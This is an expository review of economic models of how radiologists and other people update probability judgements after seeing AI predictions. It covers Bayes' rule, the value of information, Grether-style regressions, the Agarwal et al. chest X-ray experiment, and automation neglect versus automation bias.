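# Structural models of how experts update their beliefs on AI predictions

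## Combining an expert's judgement with a machine's probability

Many professionals now see an AI prediction when they make a judgement. For example, a radiologist might look at a chest X-ray and put the chance of pneumonia at 20%, then see the probability that software calculated from the same image. The radiologist must then settle on a final belief and decide whether to recommend follow-up. Economists have built models of how experts revise their beliefs in this situation. They use the models to compare experts' revisions with those that probability theory requires, and they describe the gap with a few numbers estimated from the probabilities that experts report.

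In the central work, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists an AI's predictions and recorded how their judgements changed. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. We need some probability theory to explain why this is puzzling and why it suggests the radiologists made a mistake.

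The expert's *own signal* is everything the expert knows about a case apart from the AI's prediction, including the look of the image, the patient's history, and years of training. The *AI signal* is the probability that the AI reports for that case.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

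new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as how many times more probable the signal is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) use the example of a disease that affects 2% of a population and a test that comes back positive for 96% of the people who have it and 8% of those who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 96/8, or 12, so it raises the odds of disease from about 0.02 to about 0.245, a probability of just under 20%. Although the test is good, the disease is so rare that about four out of five people who test positive are healthy.

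If the radiologist at 20% receives an AI signal with a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so a radiologist who updates correctly should end up at 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

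In the example, −1.39 plus 2.20 gives 0.81, which is again 69%. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of one half. Evidence for the condition raises the total and evidence against it lowers it, so a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1/9 would subtract 2.20 and leave the radiologist at about 3%. Because the terms add, a researcher can also attach a weight to each one and estimate the weights by regression.

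However, an AI reports a probability, and the radiologist needs a likelihood ratio. Converting one to the other depends on how common the condition is. Suppose that 10% of patients have it (odds of 1/9) and that the AI's probabilities match the true frequencies. If the AI reports 50% (odds of 1), its evidence must have multiplied the odds by 9. So a radiologist whose own estimate is 20% may be right to raise it to 69% after seeing the AI's 50%, even though 69% is above both numbers. Averaging the two would give 35%, which is much too low here because 20% and 50% are both well above the 10% starting point, so each reflects separate evidence that the condition is present.

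"Separate" here means that the two signals are *independent given the truth*, which the calculation requires. Among patients who have the condition, knowing the radiologist's opinion must not help you predict what the AI will report, and the same must hold among patients who don't have it. The two signals will still tend to agree across all patients, since both respond to disease. The assumption rules out any further reason for agreement, such as a shadow on the film that misleads both of them.

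*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how much overlap between the two signals can matter. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if the signals are independent given whether the patient has the disease. If the AI's flag merely duplicated the doctor's, the probability would stay at 6.5%. In general, the correct likelihood ratio for the AI's signal is the one that applies among cases where the expert has the same signal as in the current case. Using that ratio gives what economists call the *Bayesian benchmark*, the belief of someone who combines both signals and correctly allows for their overlap.

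### From a belief to a decision

A probability does not settle what to do. Recommending follow-up for a healthy patient (a false positive) has a cost, and so does sending a sick patient home (a false negative). If the probability of disease is p, recommending follow-up has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false positive. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Follow-up is the better choice when

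p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

The left side is the odds, so the rule is to act when the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed finding. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this ratio from how high a radiologist's reported probability had to be before the radiologist recommended follow-up. The median ratio was one half, which means a missed finding counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. Odds of one half correspond to a probability of one third.

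A radiologist whose probability is 20% (odds of 0.25) is below the threshold of one-third (odds of 0.5) and recommends nothing. At 69%, the radiologist is well above it. To move the radiologist from 20% past the threshold, the AI signal needs a likelihood ratio above 2. Weaker evidence should still shift the belief, but it doesn't change the decision.

### Why free information should not hurt

If the radiologist rates 1,000 patients at 20% and the rating is accurate, 200 of them have the condition. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the AI's report is either "high" or "low". It is "high" for 90% of the patients with the condition and 10% of those without, which gives a "high" report the likelihood ratio of 9 used above. A false negative counts as a loss of 1, and a false positive as a loss of one half.

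| Group | With condition | Without | Correct probability | Best decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, no AI | 200 | 800 | 20% | No follow-up | 200 |
| AI reports "high" | 180 | 80 | 69% | Follow-up | 40 |
| AI reports "low" | 20 | 720 | 3% | No follow-up | 20 |

The AI reduces the total cost from 200 to 60. Patients are better off on average, but 80 healthy patients now face follow-up they would otherwise have avoided.

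The general argument works the same way. The AI signal sorts patients into groups. Within each group, a person who updates correctly picks the action with the lower expected cost, and they can still choose the action they would have taken without the AI. So the expected cost in each group can't rise. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note. Good's proof assumes that people are certain of the evidence they learn, but someone reading a film may be unsure whether it shows a shadow. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that the result also holds for uncertain evidence.

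AI assistance makes decisions worse only if the expert misuses it. Suppose a weaker AI reports "high" for 60% of the patients with the condition and 40% of those without. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the correct probability after a "high" report is 27%, and a radiologist who updates correctly still recommends no follow-up. A radiologist who treats the report as strong evidence orders follow-up for 120 sick patients and 320 healthy ones. That avoids 120 false negatives but adds 320 false positives, which are as bad as 160 false negatives, so the total loss rises from 200 to 240. Amin and colleagues write the effect of AI assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the expert's knowledge, minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty is zero for an expert who updates correctly; for others, assistance can help or harm, depending on which term is larger.

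This theorem about ideal reasoners can be used to test real experts. If AI predictions make experts perform worse on average, the experts are not updating correctly. This also holds within each group, so harm in one range of AI predictions is enough to reject correct updating, even if gains elsewhere bring the overall effect to zero. Agarwal and colleagues apply the test this way.

The benchmark assumes that radiologists have correct beliefs about the AI's accuracy and combine the two signals correctly. The test does not identify which assumption fails, and Agarwal and colleagues leave the question open.

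The theorem also treats the expert's own signal as fixed. In practice, a doctor who has seen a prediction may order fewer tests or look less carefully. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses decision-makers who update correctly but incur a cost for any further information they gather after seeing AI advice. When there are only two possible states, such as a condition being present or absent, advice cannot lower the average quality of their decisions, for a broad class of information costs. With three or more states, it can. In one example, a patient may be at low risk, severely ill, or in a state where treatment does harm, and advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop investigating when further tests would have been worthwhile for the patient. Inferring from worse decisions that an expert updated incorrectly is therefore safest for a single yes/no diagnosis,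 and less secure when a doctor is choosing among several diseases or dividing limited attention among several possible findings on one image.

### Measuring how people actually update

An experiment that compares experts with and without AI measures the effect of one AI, shown in one way, to one group of people. A hospital may instead want to know the effect of a more accurate AI, or of a training course that corrects one error but not another. Researchers use a *structural* model to try to answer such questions. They estimate parameters of behaviour, here the weights that people give to different pieces of evidence, and use them to predict results under untested arrangements. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the assumption that the parameters stay the same when the arrangement changes.

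The model that the radiology researchers adapted goes back to the economist David Grether. Psychologists had argued that people neglect base rates, meaning how common something was before any new evidence came in. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested the claim in the laboratory and confirmed it for subjects who were inexperienced or had no financial motive to be accurate. His lasting contribution was the regression. It takes Bayes' rule in logarithms and puts a weight on each term:

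reported log-odds = b × log of the likelihood ratio + d × prior log-odds

Updating is correct when both weights equal one. In the radiology version, b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own evidence.

The method developed around experiments with urns and poker chips. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, quotes an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people intuitively put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at around 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. The urns were equally likely at the start, so the prior log-odds are zero and their weight, d, drops out. The likelihood ratio is about 30. A person who answers 75% has reported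 odds of 3, and the log of 3 is roughly a third of the log of 30, so that person's weight on the evidence, b, is about one third.

In the experiments that Benjamin pooled, the weights were usually below one. The average weight was 0.70 when people saw a single draw, and it fell as samples grew larger. Benjamin therefore calls the model "reduced-form" and uses the weights to describe departures from Bayes' rule, not as fixed traits that explain behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues call their own version "descriptive". These models are structural only in a limited sense. A weight estimated with one AI and one set of images is a reasonable guide to similar conditions, but it is much less reliable for an AI that presents much stronger or weaker evidence.

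Urns also have an advantage over X-rays because the experimenter knows every quantity on the right-hand side of the regression. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a later version of the urn experiment, in which a random device such as a dice throw chose between two bingo cages with known mixtures of coloured balls. The throw fixed the prior, the mixtures fixed the likelihood ratio, and the subject saw the same balls as the researchers.

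Researchers can't control how much evidence a chest X-ray contains or observe what a radiologist notices in it, and skilled radiologists get more out of the same image than weak ones. The AI has processed that image too, so its signal overlaps with the radiologist's to an unknown degree. Most chest conditions also have no definitive test to reveal the truth afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had to estimate from data what someone who updated correctly would have believed in each case. To do that, they needed the same radiologist's probability for the same patient, once without the AI's prediction and once with it, which ordinary medical records don't contain.

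## The radiology experiment and the effect of AI assistance

Agarwal and colleagues collected these paired probabilities in an experiment. They recruited 227 radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system, and varied what each radiologist saw besides the image.

The first factor the experiment varied was the AI's prediction, which came from CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. None of the experiment's images were in the training data. CheXpert takes only the image as input and outputs a probability for each of fourteen common findings. It is now an old model, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists use a probability than of how well AI can read an X-ray.

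The researchers also varied the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's note, the patient's vital signs and any laboratory results. Some notes contained very little information, such as one that read only "Trauma". Another described a 55-year-old man with vomiting and chest discomfort and listed three conditions that worried his doctor. Clinical history can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia likely, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more plausible. CheXpert did not have access to the clinical history.

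The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, with history, with AI, or with both. In each condition, radiologists used a slider to report the probability that a finding was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The interface covered 104 findings. The main results concern two broad findings that the researchers chose in advance: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (in the heart or the central part of the chest).

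### Three designs

Every radiologist in the experiment worked both with and without AI, under one of three designs. Radiologists' skill varies widely, so comparing one group that has AI with another that doesn't would take a very large sample, and their time is expensive.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Readings per radiologist | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 60 | None: 15 different patients in each condition |
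| 2 | 33 | 60 | 240 | Each patient in all four conditions, over four sessions |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | 100 | Each patient first without AI, then with it |

Design 1 can show the average effect of AI because the patients each radiologist reads with AI are chosen at random. But no radiologist sees the same patient twice in this design, so only designs 2 and 3 provide the paired probabilities needed for a model of updating.

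Both designs have a weakness. In design 2, a radiologist might remember the AI's prediction from an earlier session and use it in a reading meant to be unaided. The researchers left at least two weeks between sessions to prevent this, then checked whether it had worked. They found that radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in the previous session.

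Design 3 doesn't depend on forgetting, because the unaided reading always comes first. However, the reading with AI is also a second look at the same image, so the design can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of looking again. The researchers found no evidence in the other designs that the order of readings affected accuracy, although radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the interface. The average effects of AI were similar in all three designs.

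### Training and payment

The results would be weak evidence of how experts update if the radiologists had misunderstood the AI or made little effort. The training materials explained how CheXpert worked, how accurate it was on different findings, and that it used only the image. They also showed fifty example X-rays with its predictions. Radiologists had to answer true-or-false questions correctly before they could start. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

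Most participants came through teleradiology companies, whose radiologists read images remotely for hospitals. The researchers paid these companies about $10 per patient. The radiologists in design 2 worked for VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam, and were not paid to take part.

A random subset of radiologists in designs 1 and 3 could also win $120 for accuracy. They were less likely to win the larger the average squared difference between the probabilities they reported and the correct answers (1 for present, 0 for absent). Under this rule, radiologists have the best chance of winning if they report the probabilities they believe. For example, a radiologist who believes the probability is 30% expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting zero.

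The bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy. The participants performed about as well as radiologists doing their ordinary work. When the researchers converted the reports made with patient history but without AI into yes/no answers, about 19% were wrong, the same share as for the Stanford radiologists who originally read the films.

### The diagnostic standard

"Wrong" here means different from the *diagnostic standard*, the answer the study counts as correct. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, read the X-rays and histories of all 324 patients. The researchers averaged the specialists' five probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50%. By this rule, the two main findings were present in about 15% of cases, where a case is one finding in one patient.

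One objection is that five specialists can agree and still be wrong. If all five miss a faint shadow that the AI detects, the AI's correct answer counts as an error, and a radiologist who sensibly follows it appears to get worse.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that nobody can obtain true diagnoses for a representative set of patients. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Where tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition, so patients with test results are not typical. They also argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the joint opinion of experienced specialists, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar panels to evaluate medical AI.

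This is a reasonable defence of the panel as the best available judge. Averaging also removes much of the noise in individual opinions, but it can't remove an error that all five specialists share, so "accuracy" in this study always means agreement with the specialists.

### Average effects

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a finding than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

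A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided report reached 0.88, which would outperform 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a person who combined that information well with the AI's prediction could have outperformed both the AI and the unaided radiologist.

The radiologists moved toward the AI's predictions, but their accuracy did not improve. Without assistance, their probabilities differed from the AI's by about 21 percentage points on average, and seeing the predictions reduced this gap by 18.3%. The researchers measured error as the distance between the reported probability and the standard, so a radiologist who reports 20% for a finding that is present has an error of 0.8. The average error with the X-ray alone was 0.226. Adding the AI's prediction increased it by 0.003, with a standard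 error of 0.004, so the data are compatible with a small loss in accuracy or a gain of at most about 2%.

Clinical history, by contrast, reduced error by 4.0%. Neither kind of information saved time. Readings took about two and a half minutes with the X-ray alone, and AI assistance made them about 4% longer.

*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment's data, which the research team has released as Collab-CXR. The dataset contains every probability and follow-up recommendation, the five specialists' individual readings, and a log of the radiologists' clicks, so other researchers can recalculate the results with different measures. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) converted each probability into a yes/no answer for all fifteen findings that have AI predictions. Accuracy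 was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a small gain given how well the AI performs alone.

### How much depends on the standard

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other standards. One includes only clear-cut cases, in which the specialists' average differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. Another counts a finding as present when the specialists' average exceeds 30%. For two more, they compared each radiologist with the other participants instead of the specialists, using the average of those participants' unaided readings, made either with clinical history or from the X-ray alone.

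| Standard | Share of radiologists the AI beats | Change in error from AI | Change in error from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists (main) | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Five specialists, clear-cut cases | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Five specialists, 30% threshold | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Participants with history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Participants with X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

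Each change is relative to reading the X-ray alone and has a standard error of about 0.004, so a change must be about 0.008 or larger to be distinguished from chance.

The AI's lead over the radiologists disappears when their peers, rather than specialists, set the standard. The participants' verdicts match the specialists' in about 89% of cases, but only about 15% of cases are positive, so disagreement on the other 11% can change the ranking a lot. The participants may share habits that make them agree with one another, or the specialists may share some of the AI's tendencies, but the data don't show which. It is therefore safest to say that the AI outperformed most of the radiologists by the specialists' standard and was about average by their peers'.

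This weakens the claim that the AI is better than most radiologists, but it doesn't explain why assistance failed to help. Someone who updates correctly can benefit even from an AI less accurate than they are, as long as it adds some information. By the participants' standards, the best combination of radiologist and AI still beats 63% to 65% of radiologists, a much larger share than the AI beats alone. Yet assistance increased the radiologists' error by these standards, most clearly by the X-ray-only standard. The most favourable result for AI, a fall in error of 0.006 (about 3%), comes from treating the specialists' average as a probability instead of converting it to yes or no.

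The experiment gives weaker evidence that clinical history helps radiologists, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit is largest when the people who set the standard had also seen the history, and it disappears when they had not. This is partly expected, because a standard based only on X-rays does not reflect information outside the image. But the benefit is also too small to distinguish from chance in the clear-cut cases.

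### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average effect of AI is near zero because assistance helped in some cases and hurt in others. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by the probability that the AI reported:

- **Below 20%:** The AI was confident that the finding was absent, and seeing its prediction brought radiologists closer to the standard.
- **Between 20% and 60%:** The AI was uncertain, and seeing its prediction moved radiologists further from the standard. They also made more follow-up decisions that disagreed with it.
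- **Between 60% and 80%:** Radiologists seemed to improve, but there were too few cases to be sure.
- **Above 80%:** There were too few cases to say anything reliable.

The pattern held in broad outline under the alternative standards.

This may be partly because the radiologists' probabilities were too high to begin with. They averaged 23% across the experiment, for findings that the standard counts as present about 15% of the time. A very low AI prediction would pull them in the right direction, while a middling one could push them further up.

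Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) report a result that fits this account in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which analysed 140 of the radiologists and all fifteen findings. AI assistance increased the radiologists' error by about 3 percentage points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, and reduced it by nearly 3 points when the probability was too low by the same amount. Patel's *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, another analysis of the dataset, found that radiologists with AI were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up than radiologists with clinical history alone.

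A general tendency to report high probabilities can't fully explain this pattern of gains and losses. The same pattern remained when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the radiologists' reports to match the actual frequency of each finding.

### Why the losses point to incorrect updating

Radiologists could have ignored the AI's predictions between 20% and 60%, so the losses there are evidence that they didn't update correctly, even though gains elsewhere offset those losses. This inference works because the researchers grouped cases by the AI's prediction, which the radiologists could see. Yu and colleagues also grouped cases by how wrong the AI was, and found that predictions more than 80 points from the standard increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points. Bad predictions can therefore do serious damage, but this result isn't evidence of incorrect updating, because the radiologists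 couldn't know that the AI was wrong in those cases and even a perfect reasoner would sometimes be misled.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided probability. Assistance helped when radiologists were unsure and hurt when they were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because the analysis uses the unaided reading twice, once to sort the cases and once as the baseline for measuring improvement. If a radiologist reports 5% partly by luck and the finding is absent, their next report will tend to be higher, and so less accurate, even if the AI has no effect.

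Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who made larger errors without AI seemed to benefit more from it, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they measured unaided error and benefit on separate patients. Measuring both on the same patients can therefore be misleading. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction for a given image is the same in every reading.

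The theorem about free information says only that it can't raise the expected loss from decisions. The experiment's results are about the distance from the standard and the number of wrong decisions, and both can rise even when someone updates correctly.

For example, suppose a radiologist gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of having a condition. The AI's prediction correctly raises that probability to 40%, and 40 of the patients have the condition.

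| | Stays at 10% | Moves to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the truth | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Decision | No follow-up | Follow-up |
| Wrong decisions | 40 missed findings | 60 false alarms |
| Cost, if a false alarm counts half as much as a missed finding | 40 | 30 |

Moving to 40% is correct and reduces the cost, but it scores worse on both of the experiment's measures. Under simple distance, unlike the squared error used for the bonus, people can score better by reporting more confidence than they should have. Poor results in the range where the AI is uncertain therefore do not quite prove that the radiologists made a mistake.

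To address this, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what a person who updated correctly would have reported in the same cases. By the same measure of distance, that person would have improved in every range of AI predictions, including the range where the radiologists got worse. The evidence that the radiologists updated incorrectly therefore depends partly on how well the researchers estimated this benchmark. The radiologists also moved in the wrong direction when the AI reported a probability between 20% and 60%, raising their own probability when a correct updater would on average have lowered it.

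## Automation neglect: too little weight on the AI's prediction

The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions but did not become more accurate on average. One possible reason is that they moved too little. To measure this, Agarwal and colleagues adapt Grether's regression to an expert who already has an opinion about a case and then sees an AI's:

reported log-odds = b × update term + d × log-odds from the own signal

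The left side of the equation is the probability that the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction, converted to log-odds. The log-odds from the radiologist's own signal come from the probability that the same radiologist gives for the same patient without the AI. They play the role that the prior plays in an urn experiment, but they already reflect the image, any clinical history and how common the condition is.

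The *update term* is the log of the AI signal's likelihood ratio. It measures how far the AI's prediction should shift this radiologist's belief. We assume for now that this ratio is correct, meaning it accounts for everything the radiologist already knows.

If b and d both equal one, the radiologist reports the Bayesian benchmark. Other values are easier to picture in odds, where the weights become exponents:

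reported odds = (likelihood ratio)^b × (own odds)^d

When b is one half, a likelihood ratio of 9 has the effect of a ratio of 3. When b is zero, the radiologist ignores the AI. The weight d works the same way on the radiologist's own odds. A d below one moves that opinion towards 50%, and a d above one moves it towards certainty.

### Neglect, bias and general under-reaction

Agarwal and colleagues say that a radiologist shows *automation neglect* when b is below d, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. The opposite error, *automation bias*, occurs when b is above d.

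The table applies several pairs of weights to the radiologist who starts at 20% and receives an AI signal with a likelihood ratio of 9.

| b | d | Final belief | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | Correct updating |
| 0.26 | 1 | 31% | Automation neglect |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | Automation bias |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | Equal shrinkage |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 74% | Automation bias, although b is below one |

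In the fourth row, the radiologist discounts both sources by the same factor. The resulting probability is too close to 50%, but the relative weight on human and machine is right. Calling this neglect of the AI would be misleading, because the radiologist under-reacts to all the evidence. It is still an error, and Benjamin warns against the common assumption that only relative weights matter, because a person who underweights everything equally will usually end up with the wrong probability.

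The last row shows the reverse problem with a relative definition. This radiologist gives the AI's evidence less than its full weight but still ends up above the correct 69%, because they underweight their own doubts even more.

The distinction matters for the radiology data, where Agarwal and colleagues' preferred estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d show clear automation neglect. When they first adjust the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often findings are present, the same model gives 0.60 and 0.64, which is close to equal shrinkage.

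### What neglect costs the radiologist at 20%

Suppose the radiologist has b = 0.26 and d = 1. The likelihood ratio of 9 then has the effect of one of about 1.8, and the belief rises from 20% to only 31%. This is below the follow-up threshold of one third, so the radiologist does not recommend follow-up. The correct belief of 69% would have led to follow-up, but the radiologist makes the same decision as without the AI.

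The likelihood ratio has to exceed 14 to move this radiologist from 20% past the threshold, whereas a ratio above 2 would be enough under correct updating. If 10% of patients have the condition and the two signals are independent given the truth, the AI would have to report a probability above about 62% to change this radiologist's decision, when anything above 18% should be enough.

The loss can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients rated at 20%, correct use of the AI cut the total cost from 200 to 60. The neglectful radiologist rates patients at 31% after a "high" report and 12% after a "low" one. Both are below the threshold, so nobody gets follow-up and the cost stays at 200, the same as without the AI.

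### What automation bias costs

The weaker AI signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the correct belief after seeing it is 27%. A radiologist with b = 2 and d = 1 squares the likelihood ratio to 2.25, reaches a belief of 36% and recommends follow-up. The same radiologist would have made the right decision without the AI.

Over-reaction can also cause missed findings. Suppose a radiologist believes a patient has a 40% chance of having a condition, which is high enough to recommend follow-up. The AI then provides weak evidence against the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The correct belief is now 35%, still above the threshold for follow-up. With b = 2, the radiologist's belief falls to 30%, which is below the threshold, and the patient doesn't get the follow-up they should have had.

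However, over-reaction doesn't always change the decision. If the likelihood ratio is 9, the radiologist with b = 2 goes from 20% to 95% instead of 69%, but both beliefs lead to follow-up. With the strong AI in the 1,000-patient example, this radiologist makes every decision correctly and gets the full reduction in cost. So automation neglect can waste all the benefit of an AI that gives strong evidence, even though automation bias can be harmless with such an AI.

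### Why neglect alone cannot make a decision worse

Agarwal and colleagues generalize these examples in their first proposition. They prove that if d equals one and b is below one, seeing the AI's prediction never leads to a worse decision than having no AI, but if b is above one, it sometimes does.

"Worse" here means a higher expected cost, judged by the correct probability given both signals.

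The proof compares three beliefs, all in log-odds:

- **Without AI:** the log-odds from the own signal.
- **Correct:** the own log-odds plus the update term.
- **Reported:** the own log-odds plus b times the update term.

In each case, the radiologist recommends follow-up if the belief is above the threshold.

Start with neglect, where b is between zero and one. The reported belief covers only part of the distance from the unaided belief to the correct one, so it always lies between them. There are two possibilities:

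1. **The unaided and correct beliefs are on the same side of the threshold.** The reported belief lies between them, so it is on that side too. All three lead to the same decision, and the AI changes nothing.
2. **The unaided and correct beliefs are on opposite sides.** The unaided decision is wrong. The reported belief falls on one side or the other, so the radiologist either repeats the unaided decision or switches to the correct one.

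In neither case does the radiologist abandon a correct decision for a wrong one, which proves the first half.

With automation bias, b is above one and the reported belief overshoots the correct belief. If the threshold lies between the two, the expert switches from a right decision to a wrong one. For the radiologist at 20% with b = 2, this happens when the likelihood ratio is between about 1.4 and 2. Weaker evidence doesn't move the belief past the threshold, and stronger evidence makes follow-up correct. Such a range exists for any b above one, but it narrows as b approaches one.

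The proposition shows that harm is possible under automation bias, but not how often it happens, which depends on how many cases fall in the gap. A radiologist who over-reacts to the AI's prediction may still do better on average with the AI than without it.

If the only error of the radiologists in the experiment had been updating their beliefs too little in the right direction, the AI could not have raised the expected loss from their decisions. But they made more wrong decisions after seeing uncertain predictions, which suggests, though it doesn't quite prove, that they were also making some other error.

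### The result needs d to equal one

The proof assumes that the radiologist still gives full weight to their own signal (d = 1) after seeing the AI's prediction. If d is not one, some combination of signals will make the decision worse at almost any threshold, however small b is.

Suppose the AI's prediction contains no new information, so the update term is zero. A radiologist at 32% should stay at 32% and recommend no follow-up. With d = 0.88, the belief moves towards 50% and reaches 34%, just over the threshold, so the radiologist orders unnecessary follow-up despite having no new evidence. A d above one causes the opposite mistake. With d = 1.2, a radiologist at 35% falls to 32% and drops follow-up that was justified.

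Equal shrinkage can cause the same harm. If b and d are both one half, and the AI's evidence should move the radiologist from 20% to 25%, the radiologist instead reports 37%. This report is on the wrong side of the threshold even though the radiologist under-reacted to all the information.

The exception is a threshold of exactly one half, which applies when a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. Log-odds are zero at one half, so multiplying both weights by the same positive number can't move a belief across the threshold. Only the ratio of b to d then affects the decision, and a radiologist with b below d never does worse with the AI. Most of the radiologists considered one error worse than the other, so this exception has little practical use here.

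Agarwal and colleagues concentrate on the case where d equals one because their estimate of 0.88 is close to it. This is reasonable for a threshold of one third. With b = 0.26, d = 0.88 and the correct update term, the AI can make a decision worse only if the radiologist's unaided belief was between about 30% and 33%, and few cases are likely to fall in that range.

### The weights describe behaviour, not its cause

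Two radiologists can start at 20%, see the same prediction and both report 31% for different reasons. The first knows that the likelihood ratio is 9 but is reluctant to revise an opinion. The second applies Bayes' rule correctly but believes the AI is much less accurate than it is, and so takes the likelihood ratio to be 1.8. Both have a b of 0.26, and we can't tell them apart from their reports. But the first needs practice in combining evidence, while the second needs better information about the AI.

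Because Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open, "neglect" in their sense doesn't imply carelessness or distrust of machines.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, describe the same two readings of the weights and report a relevant experiment. (DGP means "data-generating process", here the way the AI's advice comes about.) They asked 377 US residents to look at photographs of faces and judge the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answers. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before its advice and 66% after it.

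The estimated weights were 0.51 on the AI's advice and 0.78 on the participant's own judgement. Participants showed automation neglect and also under-reacted to both sources.

About half of the participants had received details of the AI's training, its overall accuracy, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. They revised their beliefs in much the same way as the others. Ignorance about the AI could still explain the neglect, because even the informed participants put the accuracy of its "under 21" recommendations at 62% on average, when it was actually 80%. They may have been reasoning correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

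### One weight may not fit every prediction

The equation also assumes that b is the same for every prediction, which the face experiment gives reason to doubt. Participants who were almost sure that someone was under 21 over-reacted when the AI said "over 21". Their average probability that the person was over 21 jumped from 2.5% to 32%, but Bayes' rule would raise it to only about 7% if the AI's advice were independent of what the participant saw in the photograph. Participants between 40% and 50% under-reacted to the same advice. They moved up by only about 8 points, when by the same calculation a participant at 45% should have moved up by about 24.

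As a result, the log-odds equation captured only 42% of the predictable variation in how beliefs changed. A simpler rule captured 91%: people keep their belief if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%.

These participants were members of the public responding to a two-way recommendation, whereas the radiologists were experts who saw a probability, so the simpler rule doesn't carry over directly. But when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiology data, they found suggestive evidence that radiologists, too, changed their assessments most when a confident prediction contradicted a confident opinion. However, Agarwal and colleagues tried a more flexible equation with squared terms, and it implied nearly the same boundary between follow-up and no follow-up as the original.

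The strength of the evidence may also matter. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*) found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, both in a laboratory experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. They attribute this to people's imprecise sense of how informative a signal is.

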